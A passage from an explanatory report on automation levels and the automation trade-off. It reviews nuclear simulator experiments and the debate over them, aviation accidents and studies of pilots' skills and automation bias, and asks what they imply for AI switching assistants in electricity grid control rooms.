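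The averages also hide differences between the experiments. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The measure of situation awareness was broad, combining people's answers to questions about the system with errors such as following wrong advice.

The meta-analysis gives a workload tau of +0.80 for Endsley and Kaber's box game, meaning that workload rose with automation. This is hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's report that workload was lower when the computer selected. If the sign is wrong, the average tau would be about −0.38 instead of −0.24, which would strengthen the evidence for the prediction.

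Ranks also omit the size of an effect. A delay of two seconds and a delay of two minutes produce the same tau if both are statistically significant. Someone choosing a level of automation for a control room needs to know how much slower operators will be, which tau does not measure.

Endsley and others had recommended medium levels of automation as a way to gain the benefits while keeping people ready to take over. The meta-analysis found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks, and the researchers who conducted it advised against such simple rules. They thought the drawbacks increased most sharply at one particular point.

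### Where the costs begin

That point lies between information analysis and action selection. Six of the 18 experiments compared automation on either side of it, for example an aid that only diagnosed a fault and one that also recommended what to do. In these six, the reported average for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the average for return to manual control fell to −0.90. The researchers explained this by saying that people remember and understand a situation better when they have to choose an action themselves.

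The −0.90 appears to be based on only two experiments. In the meta-analysis's table of individual results, four of the six experiments have no figure for return to manual control. The other two are the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, at −0.82, and a 2011 experiment by the same three researchers, at −1. Their average is −0.91, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

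The life-support experiment also shows no drop at the proposed boundary. After the return to manual control, students whose aid had listed actions did as well as those whose aid had only diagnosed faults, and only the group whose aid had carried out the actions did worse. A tie between the first two groups and a drop for the third gives a tau of exactly −0.82. This value was included in the average as evidence that performance drops when a computer starts choosing actions, although the drop appeared when the computer started carrying them out.

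Participants in Endsley and Kaber's game recovered less well from failures when the computer had taken over implementation, which suggests the same later boundary.

If operators begin losing skills when automation selects actions, an assistant that only proposes opening a busbar coupler could affect them even though they send every command themselves. If the loss begins only when automation carries actions out, those operators would keep their skills, and the risk would start at the approval level.

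The laboratory tasks are an imperfect guide to which is right, because keeping oxygen within limits by hand takes continuous adjustment, while opening a coupler takes a single command. The skill a grid operator stands to lose is probably working out which breaker to open, and that belongs to action selection.

### Who took part, and what has followed

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Three others used experts in realistic simulations. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect. Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off holds for licensed control room operators. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the outcome probably also depends on teamwork and trust.

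The meta-analysis was not an independent check, either. Wickens, who helped develop the four stages, worked on it, and so did Manzey and Onnasch.

More recent evidence supports the prediction about failure in at least one other setting. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had people direct simulated air traffic with help from software that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the software failed to resolve a conflict, participants with the lower degree of automation stepped in faster. Unlike most of the six boundary experiments, this one measured the recovery itself.

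*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, reports that access to AI tools can make people perform much worse in safety-critical work. It illustrates the danger with an AI weather monitor that misses a microburst, a sudden violent downdraught, as an airliner comes in to land, so the crew reacts late.

A crew in that position has missed a problem because the automation did not report it. The same could happen to a grid operator who chooses and carries out every switching action by hand but relies on software to forecast overloads.

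## Tests with licensed nuclear operators

Nuclear control rooms are the closest well-studied counterpart to grid control rooms. In both, a few professionals supervise a process they can observe only through instruments, while automatic equipment handles the fastest responses. Researchers can study nuclear crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant instead of a single task. American plants must have simulators because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses them to test operators, according to *Novices as models of expert operators*.

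Nuclear engineers also have their own shorter scale of automation levels. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) uses one with five steps: fully manual, shared control, operation by consent, operation by exception and fully automatic. Operation by consent corresponds to the approval level, and operation by exception to the veto level.

### A stuck valve at four degrees of automation

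Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the routine-failure trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through written instructions and can carry out some of the steps. Eight crews each worked at four degrees of automation, one manual and three with increasing help from the software.

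The scenario, which Skraaning and Jamieson later described in detail, began with a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. For about 30 minutes, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that every relief valve closed afterwards. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew could solve the problem by closing a block valve on the same line.

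A disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall or a stopped cooling pump, then made the relief system operate again. The crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the faulty valve once more. The researchers used four variants, each with a different stuck valve and a different disturbance, and randomly assigned them to the four degrees of automation.

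The researchers measured response time, task performance, workload and situation awareness. They measured situation awareness with a questionnaire at the end of each scenario. Operators rated how important various plant readings had been, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important), and scored a point when they agreed with experts who had judged the same readings in advance.

| Measure | Prediction as automation increases | Result |
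|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Falls | Rose |
| Workload | Falls | No significant change |
| Response time with the stuck valve | Gets longer | No significant change |
| Task performance with the stuck valve | Gets worse | No significant change |

The size of the awareness effect depends on how one calculates it. Skraaning and Jamieson report a steady upward trend (p = 0.01) that accounts for 30% of the variation in scores. Jamieson and Skraaning's slide presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which dates the experiment to 2002, gives p = 0.05 for the overall difference between the four conditions. That difference accounts for about 11% of the variation when calculated with the standard formula, which reproduces the other effect sizes on the slides.

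The experiment was also better suited to finding an effect on awareness than on performance. The published statistics imply that awareness was scored for more than 20 individual operators, but response time was measured per crew, so each degree of automation had only eight response times.

### The case against generalising from students

Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that the evidence for the trade-off comes from simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They picked out the four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis whose participants were not students. There was no significant loss of awareness or significantly worse performance after a failure in any of the four. Routine performance improved with automation in only one, which tested airline pilots.

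These results weaken the case that the trade-off applies to professionals, but they are not strong evidence against it. Small experiments often fail to reach statistical significance even when an effect exists. The experiment with airline pilots produced no figures for awareness or for performance after a failure, so it could not have shown a loss in either.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that better data would fix the prediction. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that a complex system's behaviour emerges from its many interacting parts. On this view, nobody can predict how a control room crew will perform by adding up results from simpler tasks. They prefer to build prototypes, test them in realistic conditions and draw design principles from the results.

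In a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications from records of how often automatic devices had acted, for how long, and how often operators had taken over manually. The result depended on the formula, and almost any classification was possible. This gave them another reason for doubt, because if researchers cannot rank ordinary control room work by its degree of automation, they cannot easily test a prediction based on that ranking. The stuck-valve experiment avoided this problem by varying only the procedure software.

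Some engineers have also found the levels unhelpful in practice. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had discussed the levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. Some airlines had similar trouble when they tried to define rigid levels for the cockpit.

The slides include two more nuclear experiments. One, in a French simulator, did measure routine performance and found that automated procedures made it more efficient. The experiment found no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the software.

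In the other experiment, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators helped when equipment failed. Researchers searched awareness scores, performance data, video and interviews for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which operators were in the loop. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The experiment did not compare this high level of automation with a lower one, so it cannot show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

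### Five objections

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the trade-off, replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They welcomed the use of real operators but raised five objections to the experiment.

A valve in the plant stuck, but the procedure software kept working and gave no bad advice. Wickens and colleagues think a proper test needs software that stops working or makes a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong step. Software that helps with plant faults and keeps working might well improve how operators handle them.

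Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the valve fault did stop the automation. The software sent a signal to close the valves, one stayed open, and the conditions for the next step were not met. The crew then had to deal with the problem. Endsley, who otherwise sides with Wickens and colleagues, accepts that many real automation failures happen this way.

However, the experiment did not test whether operators would follow wrong advice. The grid equivalent would be software that orders a busbar coupler to open and then stops because the coupler is jammed, rather than software that recommends opening the wrong coupler. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table lists the experiment's performance result under routine work and leaves the column for return to manual control blank, which suggests that the classification was not obvious to them either.

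Jamieson and Skraaning measured performance only after the valve had stuck, as they acknowledge in their article. They could therefore test whether automation made crews perform worse after that failure, but not whether it improved their routine performance.

**The awareness measure was doubtful.** Wickens and colleagues argue that knowing that a valve is important is different from knowing whether it is open. An operator who takes over a plant needs the current values, which the awareness questionnaire did not cover. Wickens and colleagues also think the questionnaire partly tested general knowledge of the plant.

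The point about general knowledge is weaker than the point about current values, because every crew worked at all four degrees of automation. Operators' existing knowledge of the plant therefore would not explain why their scores rose with automation. The higher scores may reflect a real improvement in understanding which readings mattered, without showing that operators knew the current values.

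Skraaning and Jamieson respond that no measure of awareness has been validated enough in process control. Their questionnaire grew out of an earlier eye-tracking method, which recorded whether operators looked at the important parts of the display. The questionnaire replaced that method because analysing eye movements took too much work. The eye-tracking results had correlated moderately with an established awareness test in two studies, but that correlation doesn't support the questionnaire.

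In another nuclear study, Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found the opposite effect on awareness. More automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness, as the trade-off predicts.

The experiment had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Wickens and colleagues argue that researchers who claim an effect is absent must show that they could have detected it. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the statistical power for response time and task performance may have been low. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no significant effects (p = 0.78 for response time and p = 0.70 for task performance).

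They estimated the power of this larger analysis at 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This largely answers the objection for effects of that size or larger. They could still have missed a smaller effect, and a delay of even a few seconds could matter in some emergencies.

The operators' own ratings were consistent with the trade-off. As automation increased, operators reported worse cooperation with the software and more difficulties associated with being out of the loop. These effects were statistically stronger than the overall effect on awareness. Wickens and colleagues accuse Jamieson and Skraaning of discounting these effects because they did not suit the argument.

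Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the trade-off does not predict how operators feel. Operators might also dislike software because it is new to them. Both points are fair, but the ratings still matter to anyone introducing such software, because crews that find automation hard to work with may do well in a single experiment and then struggle on a busier shift.

In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered all five objections and stood by their conclusion that system designers lack evidence for the trade-off in complex work. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question was still open.

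### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the stuck valve depends partly on what "automation failure" means. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined the term either too narrowly or too broadly, and they use three aviation safety events to show why the narrow definition does not work.

They proposed three kinds of automation failure, and listed human and organisational mistakes separately. Software for switching on the grid could illustrate each of them:

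- **Elementary failure.** The automation loses a function, for example because its power supply fails. The switching software crashes and stops making suggestions.
- **Systemic failure.** The automation works as designed but receives bad data, or meets conditions outside those it was designed for. The software recommends opening a coupler because its model wrongly shows a line in service.
- **Interaction breakdown.** The design of the automation misleads the people using it. The software changes from the approval level to the veto level without making this clear on the screen.
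- **Human or organisational mistake.** Someone uses the automation wrongly, perhaps because of poor training or a confusing policy. An operator turns the software off by accident.

Operators can easily see a crash, but a bad recommendation based on bad data may look like any other. Researchers who test only crashes learn little about how operators handle such recommendations.

The journal published 15 commentaries on the article. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, support a broad meaning of "automation failure" because they think operators care mainly about what the automation does for them and regard any loss of that support as a failure. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to widen the concept further to cover failures among several people and machines working together. Chiou (2024),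 in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the concept's limits as the system's boundaries expand. Skraaning and Jamieson resist going much further because a term that covers every bad outcome would be hard to test in an experiment.

In one commentary, Kanaan and Donmez used the categories to classify 93 studies of automated driving. In 82 of them, the vehicle's automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two examined systemic failures. These results supported the complaint that experiments lack variety, but contradicted Skraaning and Jamieson's suggestion that experiments almost always used a sudden, unexplained loss of function.

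Another commentator, Shayne Loft, criticised the way laboratory experiments schedule failures. The experiments usually present a fixed number of failures at random moments, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not which conditions make it unreliable. In aviation and defence, Loft has observed people learn these conditions and step in accordingly. A grid operator might learn to distrust a forecast when many lines are out for maintenance.

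In her commentary, Endsley agreed with most of the earlier objections to the nuclear experiment. She added that operators completed the awareness questionnaire after they had worked out what was wrong, so it could not show what they knew when the fault occurred. She also suspected that crews came to expect a stuck valve after the first scenario, and that they had no other tasks competing for their attention.

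In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson reject the last point. Operators had to monitor the plant and diagnose accumulating problems while they dealt with the valve. Repetition did not make the task easy either, since some crews never found the block valve solution and others applied it late. Skraaning and Jamieson had randomized the order of the conditions, although they concede that a more systematic arrangement would have been good practice.

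Random order keeps any one degree of automation from benefiting because it tended to come last, but the fourth stuck valve is still less surprising than the first. The trade-off is mainly about unexpected failures, so comparing only each crew's first failure would be more informative, but it would require many more than eight crews.

The critics showed that the experiment did not fully test the trade-off, because it did not measure routine performance, give operators wrong advice or directly check whether they knew the plant's current state. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that the trade-off's supporters lack good evidence from professionals doing realistic work, and their own larger analysis found none of the predicted harm to performance. Neither result shows that grid operators will cope when an assistant makes a bad recommendation.

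The two sides agree on some next steps. Commentators widely accepted that experiments need more realistic failures, and none defended the usual ones as representative. Skraaning and Jamieson are now studying how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures, which are the hardest for them to see.

### Displays that show what the automation is doing

Automation transparency is one proposed way to help operators notice such failures. It means designing displays that show the automation's responsibilities, its goals and the effect it is having.

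*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope simulator experiments on automation transparency with licensed crews. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of automatic devices attached to individual parts of the plant. These devices block dangerous actions, regulate values such as temperature and pressure, or switch groups of components on or off in a set sequence. Operators appeared to perform better when they could see what the devices were doing.

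In the third experiment, software took over executing procedures, and dedicated displays showed what it was doing. The earlier benefits did not recur. This result matters more for AI assistants, because an assistant that plans and carries out switching is more like the procedure software than a temperature controller.

One possible explanation is that a simple device follows one rule, so an operator can predict most of what it will do next from its current state. With software that carries out a sequence of actions, the operator also needs to know the planned steps and what would change them. The experiments cannot confirm this explanation, because the displays and the operators' work differed along with the automation.

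Results from other fields are mixed too. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, reviewed tests of a leading military model of transparency. Under this model, automation should show its goals, then its reasoning, then the predicted outcome. Transparency sometimes improved task performance, but most effects on workload were weak or not statistically significant. One study reported several improvements in awareness, while another found none. The paper describes the improvements as small but gives their effect sizes as 0.6 to 0.7, which would be very large, so the intended figures were probably 0.06 to 0.07.

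Few experiments involve the kind of decision an operator makes at the approval level. Of those covered in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, only six (35%) asked people to respond to proposals from the automation, and the proposals mostly concerned unmanned vehicles.

The word "transparency" can cause confusion because, in computer networking, a transparent system is one that users do not notice. A grid company that asks for "transparent" software might therefore get displays full of explanations or software that runs invisibly. Skraaning and colleagues prefer to call the display of explanations "apparency", a term they credit to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report.

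### How far the nuclear results apply to the grid

Nuclear and grid control rooms have several things in common that most laboratory tasks lack:

- **Teamwork.** Crews share the work, so one person may notice something another has missed.
- **Expertise.** Operators know the system well and have procedures for many disturbances.
- **Several problems at once.** A stuck valve competes for attention with a leak, much as an overloaded line does with other storm damage.
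- **Automatic protection.** Reactor shutdown systems and grid relays can act before an operator does, which changes the problem the operator has to solve.

These similarities make the nuclear experiments a better guide to grid operators than the student experiments are. But there are also differences that affect what the results can predict:

- **The software's task.** The nuclear software helped crews follow procedures that people had already written. An assistant for switching would have to choose from many combinations of breakers, including some that no operator has tried. Its mistakes could be harder to recognise.
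- **The extent of the system.** A nuclear crew controls one plant. A transmission system operator manages part of a network that extends into other companies' areas, and depends on an estimate of its state.
- **The effect of a correction.** Closing the block valve isolates the faulty relief valve, whereas switching on the grid can move an overload elsewhere.
- **The last resort.** A reactor can shut down and stop generating, although it still needs cooling. A transmission system operator cannot shut down the grid without cutting off the customers it serves.
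- **Time spent with the automation.** Crews in the experiment used the software over a few scenarios. Grid operators might use an assistant for years before it makes a serious mistake, which gives them more time to learn its weaknesses but also more time to lose the habit of checking it.

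## What aviation has learned about pilots and automation

Critics of the stuck-valve experiment most wanted a test of how crews respond to wrong advice, which the experiment did not include. Researchers have run that test with pilots. Airlines and air forces have also used automation long enough to see how crews handle it in real emergencies.

### Right and wrong advice about ice

Ice can stall an aircraft's wing, so that it no longer produces enough lift, or stall the tailplane, which keeps the aircraft level. A pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but raises it to recover from a tailplane stall, so a wrong diagnosis can be fatal.

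Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a "smart icing system" that uses the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. It works out the effect of the ice from changes in how the aircraft performs and responds to its controls. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two ways of presenting such a system's conclusions. A status display described the icing, while a command display showed the pilot what to do about it.

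Nine pilots used each display, and another nine had neither. Every pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. The researchers varied whether the aid was correct, how familiar the icing was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots who had them handled icing worse than pilots with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk fields, including process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

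A status display automates information analysis, and a command display also automates action selection. The experiment, which tested pilots instead of students, therefore supports the idea that the risk increases between those two stages, although wrong status information also did harm. One plausible reason for the increase is that a pilot who still has to work out a response has another chance to notice that something does not fit.

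### A second person in the cockpit

Nuclear and grid operators work in teams, which might protect them from automation bias. Skitka's NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes experiments on this question, part of a research programme with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier.

In the first experiment, 80 students did tasks resembling a flight. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

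| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |

The aid improved the overall score, but students who had it missed far more of the unannounced events, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. A company that looked only at average performance would still want to keep the aid.

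The second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "verify" to each message helped much. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

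These pairs only weakly resembled a real crew, because the second student had 75 multiplication problems to do and could not press the buttons. Pilots working in pairs in a parallel NASA study also made such errors, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

Evidence from airlines suggests that experienced crews also check too little. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together the FAA, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, reviewed accidents, incidents and observations of ordinary flights. It found that crews regularly skipped required cross-checks of flight computer entries without consequence. The stored data are usually right, so a check seems like wasted effort.

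The group compares these checks to seat belts, because people notice their absence only in a crash. In 2009 an Emirates airliner struck its tail on take-off from Melbourne after its crew entered the wrong weight and did not catch the error. Requiring a second grid operator to approve each switching action could fail in the same way if both operators expect the software to be right.

### Which skills fade

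Pilots who rarely fly by hand may lose the ability, but some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average.

The first tests covered hand-eye skills: reading the instruments and moving the controls. Pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display showing which control movements to make, and then by hand without that display. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised flying by hand without the display in normal flying. Even so, the group stayed on course and at the right height about as well as before during the arrival and approach. The pilots had more trouble with speed during a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they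 missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. When Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer, the pilots had to follow their position on a chart and work out each next step. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all of them could still operate the old navigation equipment, so the problem was keeping track of the flight.

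Casner and colleagues also introduced faults while secretly disabling the system that normally announces them. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly compared it with the other altimeters. Twelve followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

An experimenter periodically asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. About 20% of their thoughts were about something else when the autopilot was flying, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the guidance display. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had lost practice because they had stopped following the flight whenever the computer was navigating.

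The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not measure how good the pilots had once been. Other evidence suggests that hand-eye skills need some practice too. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 57 airline pilots with very different amounts of practice and training, and found that the difference affected how well they flew.

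Grid operators seem most likely to lose the ability to work out which breaker to open. This skill is more like navigating an aircraft than holding it level. Operators might not notice the loss, because routine commands would still feel familiar.

### Four systems on the scale

Four well-known aircraft systems show where the ten levels describe automation well and where they do not.

| System | Who chooses the action | Who carries it out | Nearest level | Where the level fits badly |
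|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice in airliners | Computer | Pilot | 4 | Pilots must follow the advice, whereas level 4 lets them ignore it |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighters | Computer | Computer | 7 | The pilot can override the action |
| Autopilot on Air France 447 | Computer, within the pilot's settings | Computer, then suddenly the pilot | 7, then 1 | The level changed without anyone choosing to change it |
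| Automatic nose-down function on the Boeing 737 MAX | Computer | Computer | 10 for what it reported | Pilots could counteract it, but at first did not know it existed |

### Advice that pilots must obey

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft are on course to collide, their units coordinate instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then fly the manoeuvres.

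On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board both. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

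The Boeing's pilot followed TCAS and descended. In the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, and both aircraft continued to descend until they collided.

The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, because it did not send its instructions to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but other calls drowned out the message. The controller was also working alone at two desks. Maintenance had removed the visual warning of a conflict from his screens, and nobody had told him. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through by telephone.

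The BFU concluded that the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft could have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. International rules did not make clear which took priority, and the Tupolev operator's manual gave the controller the highest priority. The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) describes this as a pilot's duty.

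Many pilots still do not follow TCAS instructions. Using radar data from nine million flight hours over Europe, Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's going on up there?* classified only 38% of instructions as followed. Compliance was much higher 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots still flew almost a third of instructions incorrectly. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, reports that pilots moved in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Eurocontrol, which ran the study, cautioned that it was "not well placed" to measure the effect on safety, according to FlightGlobal.

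Too much trust causes a different problem. Instructors told the Flight Deck Automation Working Group that they sometimes left TCAS, the collision avoidance system, in a mode that gives warnings but no instructions after a simulator exercise. In the next exercise, crews commonly took no action to avoid an aircraft they could see, apparently because they were waiting for an instruction.

Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow instructions from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. When the autopilot is on, the function can fly the manoeuvre itself. This removes the slow or mistaken human response, although the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot.

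### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force went further with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The software predicts when a fighter is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. According to Defence Blog, it works even if the pilot is unconscious, and a conscious pilot can override it.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to keep pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The software performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure during development, according to Air Combat Command. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

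An automatic pull-up can't depend on the pilot's approval, because a disoriented or unconscious pilot cannot give it. The decision is also unusually simple, with one danger and one remedy, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. Few switching decisions on the grid meet all of these conditions.

### An autopilot that hands back control

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection.

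The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled within a minute of the disconnection. It hit the sea less than four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that the crew never identified the stall. The stall warning may have added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept as valid, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

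Casner and colleagues included a similar fault in their experiment. They blocked the system that supplies every airspeed display, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times. All but one eventually worked out the cause, but they were in a simulator, where pilots expect faults.

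The autopilot was designed to disconnect when its data became unreliable. The danger came from dropping to manual control when the instruments were hardest to interpret, so the level of automation before the fault is a poor guide to that danger. ACT ARC (2017), an FAA advisory committee on airline training, recommends that airlines develop procedures for automation that disengages unexpectedly. Switching software that stops when its grid model becomes unreliable would need similar procedures, since the operator would take over with the same unreliable model.

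### A function the pilots did not know about

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the position of these engines tended to raise the nose in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS that adjusted the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the air meeting the wing, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times using the switches on his control wheel. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

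A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They switched off the motor that moved the tail and flew on to Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that the captain's written report did not mention that step, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

Knowing about the function did not fully protect crews either. Boeing and the FAA issued instructions after the first crash, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the motor when MCAS activated in March 2019. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel to correct the tail. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once per event and never move the tail so far that pilots could not counteract it by pulling back on the controls.

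The ten levels of automation combine how much a computer reports and how much control it has into one scale. MCAS reported little to pilots, even though they could in theory override it throughout. People can use an override well only if they learn what they are overriding while the override still works.

### Why airlines gave up on fixed levels

Several airlines have tried to use levels of automation in their own rules. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that these airlines began by defining the levels strictly and arranging them in a simple hierarchy. Some required pilots to use the highest level possible in the circumstances.

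After using the strict definitions in training and in service, several airlines decided that the hierarchy did not exist. A pilot can turn on the autopilot, automatic throttle, guidance display and flight computer separately or in many combinations. It is not clear, for example, whether flying by hand with the automatic throttle on is a higher or lower level than using the autopilot with manual thrust. These airlines now let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation.

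The common advice to turn everything off when the automation is confusing has the same problem. The working group thought this advice might be too simple, because in some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot but keep the automatic throttle. It recommended that airline policies focus on managing the aircraft's path and treat automation as one tool for doing so. The finding comes from interviews, so it does not show that the new policies made flying safer.

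The group also questioned whether automation reduces workload, as the trade-off predicts. Automation helped most when pilots had the least to do. Pilots described long quiet periods in highly automated aircraft, but reprogramming the systems could add to their work when a controller changed the route or something went wrong.

Researchers are still looking for ways to help pilots at busy times. *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management* (Reitsma, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, considers higher levels of automation for managing an aircraft's systems and flight plan. High workload is a key concern of the thesis.

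### From the cockpit to the control room

The results on wrong advice and fading skills probably apply to the grid, because they concern how people check information and keep track of a situation. They are a reason for grid companies to show operators the state of the network before recommending an action. They also support the advice of Marot and colleagues that operators should keep solving problems by hand.

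The case for letting software act alone applies less well to grid control. Auto GCAS has to act within seconds, while a grid operator usually has time to study a suggestion, call a colleague or wait for another forecast.

A pilot is also responsible for one aircraft, while a grid operator shares the network with other companies. The Überlingen collision is the closest parallel, because each crew followed an instruction that would have been safe if the other crew had acted differently. Suppose software at one transmission system operator opens a busbar coupler and moves 150 MW onto a line into a neighbour's area, while the neighbour's operator makes a change by hand that adds another 150 MW to the same line. The line might have room for either change but not both.

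Aviation dealt with this by making TCAS units coordinate with each other and giving their instructions priority over the controller's. Neighbouring grid companies may use different software, or none, so they would have to agree in advance which actions need the other's consent and how to announce them.

Testing is also harder on the grid. The ground below a fighter stays the same whatever other aircraft are doing, so 1,670 successful pull-ups are good evidence that the next one will work. But the effect of opening a coupler depends on which lines are in service and how much power they carry, so past successes are weaker evidence.

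## Who decides what on the grid today

Some grid equipment already acts without waiting for approval, as Auto GCAS does in a fighter jet, but control room operators choose and order most switching themselves. No single level of automation describes such a grid, so each function has to be rated separately.

### Automation that acts within seconds

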